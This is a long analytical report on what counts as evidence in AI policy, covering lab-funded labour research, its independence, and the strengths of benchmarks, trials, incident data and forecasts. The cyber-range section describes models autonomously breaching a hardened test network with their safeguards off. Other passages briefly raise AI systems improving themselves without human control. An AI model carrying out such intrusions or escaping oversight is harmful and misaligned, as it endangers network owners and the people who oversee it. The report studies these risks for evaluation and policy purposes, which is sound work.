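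Applicants had three pages to make their case. OpenAI listed ten questions, from which occupations are losing work to whether AI adoption makes markets more concentrated. It wanted research designs that go beyond correlation to "credible identification", economists' term for separating a causal effect from other explanations. For instance, if firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors, AI might be the cause, or struggling firms might be cutting hiring and adopting AI to save money. A researcher could get closer to the answer by comparing similar firms that gained access to AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring.

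### Why Anthropic moved to large trials

In June 2026, Anthropic announced a $200 million fund to pay for trials and evaluations of public policies it considered promising (Fortune, 2026). *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 22 July, gives the details. Most projects will get $5 million to $30 million, so the fund can support roughly 7 to 40 of them. It will not directly fund anything below $1 million. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments may apply, but individuals may not.

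The 2025 grants mostly paid for evidence about the problem, such as which workers AI was affecting, whereas the fund mostly pays for evidence about remedies. Anthropic wants field experiments on how firms introduce AI, tests of retraining and job placement, and pilots of longer-lasting income support. It also wants trials of schemes that give workers a share in AI's profits, and of public spending such as guaranteed jobs.

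Anthropic made the move partly because it found many small grants hard to manage at once. It also expects large projects to achieve more. In the agenda, it doesn't cite any findings from the small grants, so their scientific results don't seem to have driven the decision.

There is a good scientific argument for it anyway. A $50,000 study can analyse existing data, but those data describe an economy that AI has only begun to change, and they don't cover most of the remedies, which nobody has tried at scale. Trials are expensive. Giving 1,000 people $1,000 a month for two years costs $24 million in payments alone, and Anthropic wants income pilots at "livable levels", which would cost more.

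Even a large trial may lack external validity, meaning that its result may not hold in other settings. The relevant setting here is an economy with widespread job losses. Retraining may work well for 500 people in a city with plenty of vacancies and fail when 50,000 people compete for the same openings. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and suggests a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands selected programmes for its job seekers. This would show whether the programmes can grow quickly without getting worse, but it would provide less evidence about what happens when employers have stopped hiring.

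Anthropic is also willing to fund ambitious pilots without random assignment, where it thinks trials alone would add only a little to what people know. That could be the right choice for a guaranteed-jobs scheme covering a whole town, since it is hard to split a town into two groups. But without a good comparison, such a pilot might show that a scheme is practical and popular but not that it made people better off.

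The company wants grantees to publish what they are learning at key milestones instead of only at the end. It argues that AI could change society faster than the usual cycle of funding and publication, and that an early signal can be "worth more than an answer that arrives too late". For example, a five-year trial of income support might produce results after governments have already had to decide on a policy.

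Early results are less reliable, though. A researcher who checks a trial at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of finding an effect when there is none. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger results at the early checks, and Anthropic would do well to ask for this correction. Otherwise a government might adopt a programme whose first-year results were good only by chance.

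Under the new design, a PhD student with a good idea needs an institution willing to run a project worth at least $1 million, because the programme's page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, now presents only the fund. Anthropic would consider a partner that runs many small pilots and expands the ones that work, which leaves one way to get a smaller project funded.

Even $200 million may not be enough. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published in October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval, and wrote that "bolder approaches may be needed" on jobs. The fund could make large donations or pay particular groups of people directly.

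### The criteria compared

| | Anthropic grants (2025) | Anthropic symposium (2025) | OpenAI policy grants (2026) | OpenAI Exchange (2026) | Anthropic fund (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of evidence** | Original empirical studies | Policy briefs based on empirical evidence | Legal, historical, economic or empirical work on OpenAI's ideas | Empirical studies using OpenAI's data | Field trials, pilots, programme evaluations |
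| **Rigour** | Econometrics, data analysis or new data | No method specified | Method must suit the question and build on earlier work | Credible identification for causal claims | Large randomised trials preferred, but not required |
| **Feasibility** | Small enough to finish in time | Clear path to adoption within 18 months | Credible plan and budget | Must fit data, privacy and legal limits | Experienced institution; potential to scale up |
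| **Speed** | 6 months | 4 weeks to apply for Washington, 11 for London | 6 to 12 months expected | 2 to 12 months | No fixed length; results at milestones |
| **Who may apply** | Mainly economists, data scientists and PhD students | Researchers and policy practitioners | Organisations | Researchers, with priority for a publication record or unique data | Universities, institutes and nonprofits |
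| **Data access** | Help with public usage data | None offered | None offered | Private usage data, but no conversations | None offered in the agenda |
| **Publication** | Recipients share findings | Authors present at the event | No review rule in the call | Through OpenAI's review | Public updates; no review rule in the agenda |

How quickly a policy can be adopted is separate from how quickly a study can be finished, and only the symposium call set a deadline for adoption. Anthropic dropped that requirement in 2026, which makes sense for a fund meant to test ideas with no precedent.

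Google DeepMind doesn't seem to run a similar open call, but its parent company, Google, funds the same kind of research by other routes. Johnson (2026), in *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*, announced another $15 million for think tanks and universities from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, bringing the total since 2023 to over $35 million. The announcement lists some recipients and three broad themes but no selection criteria. Through its *AI & Economy Research Program*, Google also supports outside researchers and hosts the MIT economist David Autor on a three-year fellowship. Microsoft comes closer to an open competition. It chose the 2026 fellows of its AI Economy Institute through a third "global research call", on how companies at the forefront of AI adoption are changing work (Microsoft, *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms*).

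### How independent is the research?

The Exchange gives researchers the most data and has the tightest control over what they publish. Researchers keep "independence in study design and analysis", but OpenAI coordinates publication to ensure "accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context". Some review is reasonable, because a carelessly prepared table could reveal a customer's private information. But "appropriate context" is worrying because it could cover almost any objection to an unwelcome finding. OpenAI set no time limit for its review and didn't say whether a researcher could publish over its objection. It described all the terms as preliminary, so the signed contracts may settle these points. Limiting the review to 30 days and to privacy and legal matters would remove most of the problem.

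Such a review can distort the evidence even if researchers report their results honestly in every published paper. Suppose ten funded studies find that AI eliminates jobs and ten find that it doesn't. If half of the unwelcome studies are held up in review, the public sees ten reassuring studies and five worrying ones.

Former staff have accused OpenAI of putting advocacy ahead of research. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher there, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to sources who spoke to WIRED. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* repeats this account and adds that at least one other member of the team had left in the preceding months. WIRED's four sources alleged that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research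 on AI's negative effects. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had only expanded the team's scope.

All the later coverage relies on a single account, WIRED's, which draws on several sources and a written message. That account supports the claim that people inside the team felt pressure, but it doesn't establish how many findings OpenAI held back, if any. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because a team's scope can grow while its freedom to publish shrinks. Fortune (2024) had earlier reported that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness group, which included the economic research staff, and moving its members to other teams. Six months after the WIRED story, OpenAI invited outside economists to work under a publication review.

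Anthropic has less obvious control over publication, but it has a great deal of control over which questions get money. In 2025 its own economists planned to choose the grant winners, and its 2026 agenda does not name any outside judges. When the non-profit Equitable Growth (2024) invited proposals on AI, by contrast, it listed its advisory committee, which included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jason Furman. Naming the judges lets applicants and readers check who they are, though it doesn't make the judges impartial. One member of that committee, Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania, also advises Anthropic. The Public Benefit Fund won't be very independent of Anthropic, because the company will own it outright, although Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

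The two companies may also be biased in different directions. Anthropic's chief executive has repeatedly warned of large job losses, so studies that find them would support him. OpenAI's Lightcap has denied seeing any such losses. If both companies pay for research on the same question, readers can at least compare the answers, and agreement would be more convincing than either answer alone.

That comparison works less well if the same organisations take money from several AI companies. American Compass presented at Anthropic's symposium and is in Google.org's 2026 group. The Urban Institute is also in that group and is a partner in one of OpenAI's projects. Having several such funders makes a think tank less dependent on any one lab but more dependent on the industry. People also move from policy research to the labs. Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three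 academics who led California's expert report after the SB 1047 veto, will become its first chief global affairs officer.

In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (September 2026), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor described the social sciences as "funding-starved" and asked what they would lose by taking Anthropic's $200 million. A researcher who hopes for a second grant may avoid awkward questions without being told to, and no publication clause can prevent that.

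### The questions the calls leave out

Almost every question in these calls concerns how society should adapt to AI, and very few concern whether governments should slow or restrict its development. All five of Anthropic's priorities and all ten of OpenAI's research questions take the technology's arrival as given. Applicants for OpenAI's policy grants could challenge the company's ideas, but they had to start from one on its list. Google.org asks what energy and infrastructure "AI leadership" will need, which assumes that leadership is the goal.

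There are partial exceptions. One of OpenAI's 14 grants went to the Institute for Security and Technology for work on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. The institute will define warning signs and decide which should trigger a coordinated response by companies and governments. Anthropic accepts proposals outside its five priorities. It also wants studies of how taxes on computing or automation would affect adoption, which such taxes could slow.

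Anthropic considers the larger question legitimate enough to put on its own research agenda. In May 2026 it listed the questions for its in-house Anthropic Institute (Anthropic, 2026). One is whether AI companies, working with governments, could control how fast AI spreads through each sector of the economy, much as a central bank uses interest rates. Another is how anyone could slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, and whether governments or companies should have that power. Outsiders can work on these questions as Anthropic Fellows, but only for four months and with the institute's staff as mentors. Anthropic's own staff are therefore much more closely involved in research on restraining the labs than in research on income support and retraining, for which it invites outside institutions to run large independent projects.

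Anthropic's policy work shows the same split. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents two frameworks, one on preparing the economy and one on governing advanced AI, including government power to block dangerous deployments. The $200 million goes with the economic framework, but the governance framework depends just as much on untested remedies, such as independent evaluations that may not catch a dangerous model.

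This may be partly because economic policies are easier to test. A government can give an income to some people and not others, but it can't randomly pick half the world's AI labs and pause their development. Still, researchers could study a slower rollout on a smaller scale. Anthropic already wants experiments that randomise how firms introduce AI. If some of those firms got a system a year later than the rest, researchers could measure how the delay affected their workers and how much output they lost. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) quotes the company's chief economist, Peter McCrory, on the related question of whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them: "I don't actually know if it's possible or not."

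## What kinds of evidence about AI exist, and what can each one show?

Labs, investors and legislators all ask for evidence about AI, but they disagree about what counts. On a narrow view, only past harms and measured effects count as evidence. Casado came close to this view when he dismissed hypotheticals, as did Lofgren when she objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties.

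Newsom asked for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on the day he vetoed SB 1047. Besides observed harm, the report counts modelling, simulation, historical cases and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, as evidence.

They argue that people can often predict harm without having seen it, just as nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. That's true, but physicists had a well-tested theory of fission to work from, and the Manhattan Project still tested its plutonium design in New Mexico before using it. The example therefore supports predictions from good theories more than predictions in general, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what the next AI model will be able to do.

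They also think the science of AI is too immature for anyone to insist on randomised trials, as people often do in medicine. That immaturity is a fair reason to admit more kinds of evidence, but also a reason to trust each kind less.

Worse, the narrow view can never justify a measure against the first occurrence of a harm. Its conclusions also depend heavily on when someone applies it. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, following an international expert report, listed scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations as risks with clear evidence of harm. They described the evidence for hacking, biological attacks, large effects on jobs and loss of control as unclear but growing. Seventeen months later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

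So the broader view seems right, but it's only useful together with some way of telling how far each kind of evidence goes.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score their models. Benchmarks are quick to run and make models easy to compare, so developers often cite them. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief for policymakers, suggests checking claims based on benchmarks by asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

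They try this on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that even experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. Some developers present a high score as proof of graduate-level reasoning. The brief considers three claims that someone might make from the same score:

- **The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.** GPQA mostly supports this, since it tests exactly that.
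- **The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences.** This needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions.
- **The model can reason at graduate level in general.** GPQA largely fails to support this. It contains no logical puzzles or philosophy, for example, and nobody has shown that GPQA scores track performance in real graduate programmes.

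Salaudeen and colleagues look at five kinds of validity to decide whether a test matches a claim. Content validity means that the test covers all the relevant cases. Criterion validity means that its results agree with an established measure. Construct validity means that it measures the intended ability and not something else, such as skill at answering multiple-choice questions. External validity concerns whether the result holds in other settings. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores, for instance whether this disadvantages some groups.

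The brief acknowledges that its ratings of GPQA are subjective. Even if a benchmark doesn't support a claim, the claim may still be true. A model with a high GPQA score may well reason at graduate level, but one would need other evidence to know.

A low benchmark score can be more informative than a high one. In an essay published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, a researcher who has worked on this problem in biology describes an example. While models did worse than experts on written biology questions, companies could use the benchmarks to help rule out danger, since a model that can't answer the questions probably can't guide anyone through the work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. After that, the benchmark could no longer rule out danger. It couldn't establish danger either, because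 a model that writes good answers may still be unable to help a beginner succeed in a laboratory.

### Capability tests in realistic settings

Testers can narrow the gap by making the test more like the real task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published on 1 December 2026, reports results from its hardest range so far.

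Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, the institute had planted a weak route for models to find. This time it planted none, and it had security experts review the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
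|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row is strong evidence of how often the model succeeds on this network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would manage such a streak only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. But because all twelve runs were on the same network, they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on other networks.

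The test conditions also matter a lot, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes them. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it or responding. Because of a setup error, the models started with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they were roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

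Testing the models with safeguards off is appropriate for learning what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a user could do after getting around the safeguards. It would be a flaw if the result were used to predict what a member of the public could do with the released product. The lack of a security team is a more serious limitation, because the test can't show whether the models would escape detection.

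Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access, and the institute thinks their abilities probably extend beyond what it saw. It also notes that more time or different prompting might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model's failure doesn't prove it could never have succeeded.

The test is fairly good evidence that these models can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened network from a high-level goal, without human help, if nobody is trying to stop them. Some press coverage compared the five hours of the fastest run with the five months that people had spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out that those people were building the network, not attacking it.

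### Uplift studies and other trials

A cyber range tests the model alone, but many worries about misuse concern what a person could do with a model's help. Researchers study this with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet only (76 people) or the internet plus leading AI models (77 people). Participants then spent up to eight weeks in summer 2025 on a set of laboratory tasks, without human guidance. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) did so.

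The trial can't rule out that AI helped. Because so few people finished, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. This trial was big enough to detect a jump of about 15 percentage points, and it found no sign of one.

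Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before getting stuck. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

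A trial's results also depend on how skilled people are at using the model. METR notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures could have helped with troubleshooting. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. More experienced users might have gained more, and the trial doesn't cover experts, who may be the greater concern.

The type of task also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied biology tasks that people do entirely on a computer. Novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. The two studies don't contradict each other, but a politician who read only one would get quite a different idea of the risk depending on which one it was.

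Trials of AI in education have the same difficulty. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tutors that share a researcher. One suggested that a little AI-assisted maths practice might help struggling middle-school pupils. The other, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, randomised access to a tutor among 2,379 undergraduates. Comparing sections of the same course, it found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online system.

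Random assignment makes it likely that the tutor caused the drop in those courses, but a school board can't infer from the result what a different tutor would do for 12-year-olds. A government that wanted to fund or restrict AI tutors in general would need trials across several ages, subjects and products.

### Incident records

Incident records list harms and near misses that someone noticed and reported. The best-known public collection for AI, the AI Incident Database, draws mainly on news stories. A single well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible outside the laboratory, which no benchmark or simulation can do.

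These records are much worse at showing how common a harm is. Suppose a database gains 100 cases of AI-assisted fraud in one year and 200 in the next. AI may have become better at fraud, twice as many people may have been using it, or journalists may have taken more interest. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how many people used AI and what share of cases reached the database, and usually nobody knows either.

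Incident counts usually understate the harm from AI, and by different amounts for different harms, because some incidents are less likely to be noticed or reported. A car crash leaves a police report, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty system may never find out why. Fraud victims often can't tell whether the criminal used AI, and a company that has been hacked may prefer not to disclose it. The developer's logs might show whether AI was used, but developers have mostly been free to keep them private. Laws such as SB 53 now require some developers to report serious incidents.

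It can also lag. Three weeks before the NCSC announced the marked rise in attacks, Martin reported that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. The count of flaws gave earlier warning, but it's ambiguous, because each flaw that defenders fix is one fewer for attackers to use.

Records of past incidents are weakest as evidence about new types of harm. Bommasani and colleagues mention a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000. Nobody could have used that list to predict the 1988 worm, a self-copying program that got into 5% to 10% of all computers on the internet within a day. But the article also argued that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure, and this reasoning about how the systems worked turned out to be a better guide than the count of past crimes.

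### Usage data and employment statistics

Evidence about AI's effect on jobs comes from two sources that are hard to connect. AI companies know what people ask their models to do, and governments know who is employed, but few researchers can see both for the same people.

Usage data such as Anthropic's Economic Index show which tasks people bring to one company's product. They don't show what happens to the worker. If requests for help with coding double, programmers may be getting more done, their employers may be about to hire fewer of them, or hobbyists may have taken up programming. Employment statistics can show that fewer young people work in an occupation, but not why.

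Two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, combined the sources in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They used records of what people do with Claude to estimate which occupations were most exposed to AI, then looked at those occupations in US survey data. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation. The second result was only just statistically significant. Both sides of the argument between Amodei and Lightcap could cite this paper.

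*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, found a clearer decline using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Higher interest rates and a slowdown in hiring after the technology industry's pandemic boom could explain some of the drop. The decline remained when the researchers left out technology firms, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

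In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Many of the workers used chatbots, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

These findings could all be right. The Danish study mainly covers people who already had jobs, while the American ones found the change among people looking for a first job. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff, pay and unemployment could look normal for years. The studies also cover different periods, and the Danish surveys ended in 2024.

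None of these studies randomly assigned AI, so none can rule out other causes the way a good trial can. The evidence that AI has reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs is therefore suggestive. The evidence against large effects on workers as a whole was fairly strong for the period up to 2025, but it is a poor guide to what more capable models will do.

### Forecasts and expert surveys

When people can't measure something yet, they often ask experts. Senator Wiener, for example, cited a survey of AI researchers in defence of SB 1047. A survey like this measures concern but doesn't give a probability, and nobody can later check whether the respondents were right.

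A forecast can be checked if it is specific enough. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) to predict the result of the biology trial. According to METR, the result surprised most of them because they had expected AI to help more than it did, and several then lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

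In cybersecurity, by contrast, experts' forecasts were too low. The AI Security Institute has had to raise its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. Its head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reported. So a reader can't correct for expert error by assuming that experts always exaggerate or are always too cautious.

The difference may arise because hacking happens entirely on a computer, so a model that gets better at it can act on the improvement directly, while in a laboratory somebody has to carry out the model's advice by hand. This is only a guess from two cases, but if it's right, people should be more careful about using written tests to predict physical results than digital ones.

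Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 77 experts have all read the same impressive benchmark scores, they may all make the same mistake, and asking another 77 wouldn't correct it.

Forecasts of catastrophe have hardly any track record to check. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the events they give a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Establishing this takes dozens of forecasts with known outcomes. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 2% and another puts it at 20%, the decade will most likely end without one, and that would hardly settle who was closer. A good record on ordinary questions is some reason to trust a person on this one too, but it requires a large extrapolation.

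Even so, forecasts are worth collecting before a study's results come out, because they record what people expected. Without them, people could easily have said in February 2026 that everyone had known novices would struggle.

### Simulations and historical analogies

Bommasani and colleagues rely on three main historical cases. The energy industry is the one that best supports simulation, because its own researchers modelled climate change decades before most of the damage. Bommasani and colleagues cite ExxonMobil's projections of global warming, which they put at 63% to 83% accurate, and a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, which described a 25% rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic. If that meant 25% above the 1968 level, the forecast was too high, since the concentration rose by about 14%, from roughly 323 to 370 parts per million. It was still right about the direction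 and useful for policy. But those climate models were based on well-understood physics, whereas simulations of how AI will develop mostly extend past trends.

Research on smoking shows how much observational evidence can establish when a trial would be unethical. Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped run the streptomycin trial, co-wrote one of the early studies of smoking. In 1954 the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate than non-smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research but emphasised uncertainty in public, and the first mandatory warning on cigarette packs came only in 1966.

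This is good evidence that companies with private knowledge of a risk sometimes hide it, so it supports disclosure rules. It isn't evidence that AI is as dangerous as cigarettes, or that AI companies are hiding anything. Bommasani and colleagues write that they don't mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives.

They use the early internet to argue that weaknesses become hard to remove once everyone has built on top of them. The analogy is reasonable, though they acknowledge that developers can test an AI system in isolation and have more control over its release. Their estimate of the mistake's cost is hard to use because they write that it costs the US millions of dollars a year, but also put consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

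The main weakness of analogies is that writers can choose which ones to use. In all three cases, the harm was real and governments were slow to respond. The writers selected moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so the cases are instructive but favor acting early. Casado chose GPT-2 and the 2024 election, where he thinks the feared harms didn't happen. A fairer test would list technologies that alarmed experts early on and count how many proved dangerous. Neither side has done this, so the analogies can show how things might go wrong but not how likely that is.

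### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

Findings about what a model can do tend to last longer than findings about what models can't do, which may hold only until the next release. GPT-6.2 Astra will still be able to break into Zero Energy in two years, and its successors probably will too. But someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, would have concluded that AI couldn't yet break into a hardened network without a planted route, which was wrong by mid-November.

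Tests also go out of date for the same reason. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of the AI Security Institute's easier ranges, completing the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, which models solved the first time it was used. METR observes that models seem to beat most biology benchmarks within months.

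Trials are slower still. AI companies launched four new frontier models while the biology trial was running, and its paper came out six months after it ended. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, so it would be a mistake to cite the 2025 result as evidence that current models are safe. The trial's baseline, that about one novice in 15 finished the core tasks with the internet alone, should remain useful because it has little to do with AI.

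More research doesn't necessarily keep the evidence up to date. The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 causal studies of AI in education in November, up from 20 in March. The new papers appeared between October 2025 and June 2026, but many of them must have tested tools that schools could replace with better ones by the time the papers came out.

Employment statistics go out of date more slowly, because firms take time to change how they hire, but they always describe the past. A forecaster can update a forecast in an afternoon. Historical cases don't go out of date, though AI may change enough to make an old comparison misleading.

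METR's essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check each new model in between. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark cost, and finding people able to run it was harder than paying for it. The plan depends on a company being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. A company can do this for a model on its own servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

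## How can a reader tell a well-supported proposal from a weak one?

Evidence that AI causes a problem isn't yet evidence for any particular solution. A policy proposal depends on a chain of claims, and each one needs its own support:

1. The problem exists and is of a certain size.
2. AI causes it, or at least makes it worse.
3. The remedy has worked somewhere.
4. The remedy would work in this place and at this scale.
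5. Its benefits would exceed its costs.
6. It would do better than the alternatives, including doing nothing.

A chain like this can be doubtful even if every step looks solid. If each of the six claims had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26% (0.8^6). Real claims aren't independent, so this is an illustration.

Some proposals can still be worth adopting if one of the claims behind them is false. Job training, for example, may be worth paying for whatever caused the job losses, but the case for a tax that makes AI companies pay for lost jobs depends heavily on AI being the cause. A reader short of time should check the claim that would weaken the proposal most if it were false.

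Most of the evidence offered in AI debates concerns the first claim. In the fight over SB 1047, neither Lofgren nor Wiener offered a study of whether safety protocols or yearly audits would reduce the dangers. Anthropic's nine economic policies and a16z's single federal standard also came without estimates of their benefits. This is partly excusable, because nobody can have good data on an untried remedy, but a proposal's backers can say that they lack it. Legislators would have to address most of the later claims in the statement that Ramaswamy and Perault want attached to state AI laws.

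### How GRADE rates evidence

Medicine has the most developed tool for this. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system that health researchers use to rate how certain they are about the effect of a treatment on a particular outcome, given all the relevant studies. It has four levels:

- **High:** the true effect is very likely close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** it is probably close, but could be substantially different.
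- **Low:** it may well be substantially different.
- **Very low:** it is probably substantially different.

Randomised trials start with a high rating and observational studies usually start with a low one. Assessors then lower the rating if the studies were badly run, disagree with each other, include too few people for a precise answer, or if studies with less welcome results seem to have gone unpublished. They also lower it for indirectness, when the people, treatment or outcome in the studies differ from those the decision is about. They can raise the rating of observational studies if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. For example, the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was stronger because heavier smokers had higher rates of the disease.

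The biology trial by Hong and colleagues starts with a high rating because it is randomised. An assessor would lower that rating for imprecision, because so few participants finished, and for indirectness if the question is about the models of late 2026. The final rating would probably be low or very low, even though the researchers did nothing wrong.

Formal grading is also too slow for most findings about AI models. The US Department of Education runs a similar service for schools and training, the What Works Clearinghouse. According to Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?*, its reports often include only studies that were available at least a year earlier, and sometimes two or three years earlier.

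GRADE has a second part, the evidence-to-decision framework, because certainty about an effect doesn't settle what to do. A panel writes down its judgements on how serious the problem is, how large the remedy's good and bad effects are, and how certain it is of them. It then considers how much the people affected value each outcome, what the remedy costs, who gains and loses, and whether the remedy is acceptable and feasible. Finally, it recommends for or against the remedy, strongly or conditionally. How certain a government must be before it acts is a separate question. Even without a panel, a reader can use this list of considerations to notice what a proposal has left out.

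### Why "it worked there" isn't enough

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue that a good trial establishes only that a policy worked where researchers tested it. To conclude that it will work in a new place, one also has to know from other evidence that it would play the same causal role there, and that the other things it needs ("support factors") are present.

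A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers how to feed their children better. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. In many Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so the programme was often teaching mothers who didn't control the food.

Their other main case is about scale. In the 1980s, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned pupils to small or ordinary classes, and those in the small classes learned more. California began cutting class sizes statewide in 1996. Schools suddenly needed thousands more teachers and rooms, and hired many teachers who were not fully qualified. Evaluators could not establish that the smaller classes had raised achievement. Tennessee had needed only a few extra teachers, so its trial did not reveal the risk of a shortage.

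*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis tests the combination of the model, the doctors and the way they work. A good result wouldn't support a rule that lets the model diagnose patients on its own, because the doctors may have caught the model's mistakes.

### Judging sources without peer review

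Much AI research first appears as preprints, papers that researchers make public before other experts review them. Insisting on peer review therefore means missing most of the recent work, but a reader who accepts everything will end up relying on marketing.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how 96 experts chose sources for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research. They used their own judgement of each source's originality, impact, and transparency about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views.

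Transparency seems the most useful of these tests, because a reader can check it without being an expert. A company report that gives the number of test runs and their conditions is worth more than one that gives only the score. Impact is less useful, since a famous paper can be wrong and a paper from last week has not had time to influence anyone.

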